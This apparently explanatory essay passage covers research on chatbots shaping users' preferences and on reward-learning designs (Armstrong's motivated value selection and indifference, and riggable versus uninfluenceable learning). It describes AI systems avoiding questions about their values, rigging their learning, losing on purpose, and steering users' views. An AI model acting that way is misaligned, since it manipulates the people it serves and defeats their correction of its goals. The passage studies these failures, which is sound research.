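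Asking users again later would only partly help. If a woman regrets letting a chatbot judge her marriage, her answer is informative. If she is glad, she may have seen something true about her marriage, or she may have adopted the chatbot's view of marriage along with its verdict. Her standards from before the conversation would be better evidence, but the researchers had no record of them.

Sharma and colleagues summarise experiments by other researchers. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model produced text that leaned towards its opinions. People who talked to a flattering AI about a quarrel became less willing to make up. As Sharma and colleagues describe them, neither result shows whether people approved of how they had changed.

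Some users have a preference about who should shape them. Sharma and colleagues describe people who called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. The researchers don't assume that deferring is always harmful, since adults sometimes choose to submit to someone's authority. But a wish to defer to Claude that grew over a hundred messages with Claude is poor evidence that the person would have accepted the arrangement at the start. An AI that treated that wish as permission would be relying on approval it had helped to produce.

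### Removing the AI's reason to interfere

Ratings like these can push a chatbot's training in the wrong direction. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and this didn't much change how often such replies appeared. So the model was less of a problem than the raw ratings, but it didn't protect users. A more direct approach is to design the learning process so that the AI has nothing to gain by changing what it learns.

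*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how an AI can have a reason to avoid learning what it ought to do. In one example, an AI thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask which is right, though it already predicts that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains undecided, counts each death as half a point, and scores 1.5 by killing three people, so it chooses not to ask.

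Armstrong's remedy is a condition on how the AI's opinions can change:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, a is any action the AI could take, and h is any fact. The left side is the probability the AI expects to assign to C(u) after acting, and the right side is the probability it assigns now. If the AI can predict which way it will change its mind about what is right, it should have changed its mind already. So an AI that expects to hear "cake" must already believe that cake is the right answer, and it gains nothing by not asking.

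Under this condition, the Russian's steward has no reason to manipulate him, but its designers have to choose between the socialist he is at twenty-five and the landowner he is at forty-five. If the steward treats what he says at forty-five as the authority on what he really wants, and can predict what he will say, it has to side with the landowner while the man is still twenty-five. If it treats what he says at twenty-five as the authority, it can side with the socialist for good.

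Armstrong's second design avoids this choice by letting the AI serve one utility function now and another later. When the AI gets the signal to switch from u to v, its score becomes (leaving out constants from earlier switches)

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

Here u→v means that the switch goes through, and u→u means that something blocks it. The designers make blocking possible but extremely unlikely. The AI loses the score it expected from serving v and receives the score it would have expected from continuing to serve u. Suppose the steward expects to score 45 by serving the socialist's values and 60 by serving the landowner's. Without the adjustment, it gains 15 by hurrying his disillusionment. With the adjustment, it expects 60 − 60 + 45 = 45 after the switch, the same as if there were no switch, so it has no reason to hurry or delay the change.

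Armstrong acknowledges that this indifference has drawbacks. Until the switch, the AI acts as if it would never happen. The day before the man's change of heart, the steward would ruin the estate to give the peasants a tiny extra benefit, even though it would be working for the landowner the next morning. The AI also has no reason to keep the switching mechanism in good repair.

Indifference removes only the steward's own stake in the change. If the young man's values include remaining a socialist, then u includes this too, and the steward will help him remain one because he wants it. That seems right if his wish is sound, but the steward will help him just as much if a friend talked him into the wish last month.

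Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave more precise conditions for an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the AI's actions can't change the reward function that it expects, on average, to learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the AI's actions can reveal but not alter:

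P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

An AI learning a reward function can be compared to a child who will take up whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Banking would earn her 10 points and medicine 1. If her parents agree with each other, her learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them only reveals what both think. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because she expects the same average result from both, but her choice of parent can still change the answer. If she knows that her mother will say banking and her father medicine, she can rig the process by asking her mother.

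Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program should want White or Black to win, and the program plays that side. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule about what it should want without changing which side it plays, so that it plays the side it should want to lose. The chance that it should want White to win stays at one half, so the process counts as unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

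The researchers also trained simple agents on the career example, using a small grid where agents lost 0.1 points per step. The standard agent learned by asking a parent. A "counterfactual" agent used the answer the mother would give under a fixed policy of going straight to her, whatever the agent actually did. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's score by its own reckoning | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
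|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wasted steps asking a question whose answer it already knew. The second case is more worrying. The agent knew that either parent would say medicine, so it asked neither, stayed officially undecided and pursued money. A steward that suspected what the Russian would say about some plan could avoid asking about it in the same way.

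Counterfactual learning can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to follow instructions in an envelope. If somebody will put the instructions there in an hour, the AI can write them itself, but it can't change what somebody put there an hour ago, or what somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the AI on. For preferences about change, this means learning from records people made before the AI could affect those people, or from a prediction of what they would have wanted without it.

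This protects against the hypnotist's trick if the AI is the hypnotist, but not if someone else shaped the person's preferences first. No AI could have influenced Huck's letter to Jim's owner, for example. Huck wrote it sincerely, after much thought, in line with everything he believed about what he ought to become. An AI that had to follow the letter would have an uninfluenceable learning process, but it would still send Jim back. The prediction would be no better if it stopped when Huck finished the letter. Armstrong himself wrote in 2015 that getting an AI to arrive at values that are good for people was the "much bigger" part of the problem.

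In the novel, Jim is saved because Huck can tear up the letter. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. So if the AI's designers let Huck take back what he wrote, they also give the AI a chance to talk him into or out of doing so. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier for people to correct, but they don't propose one.
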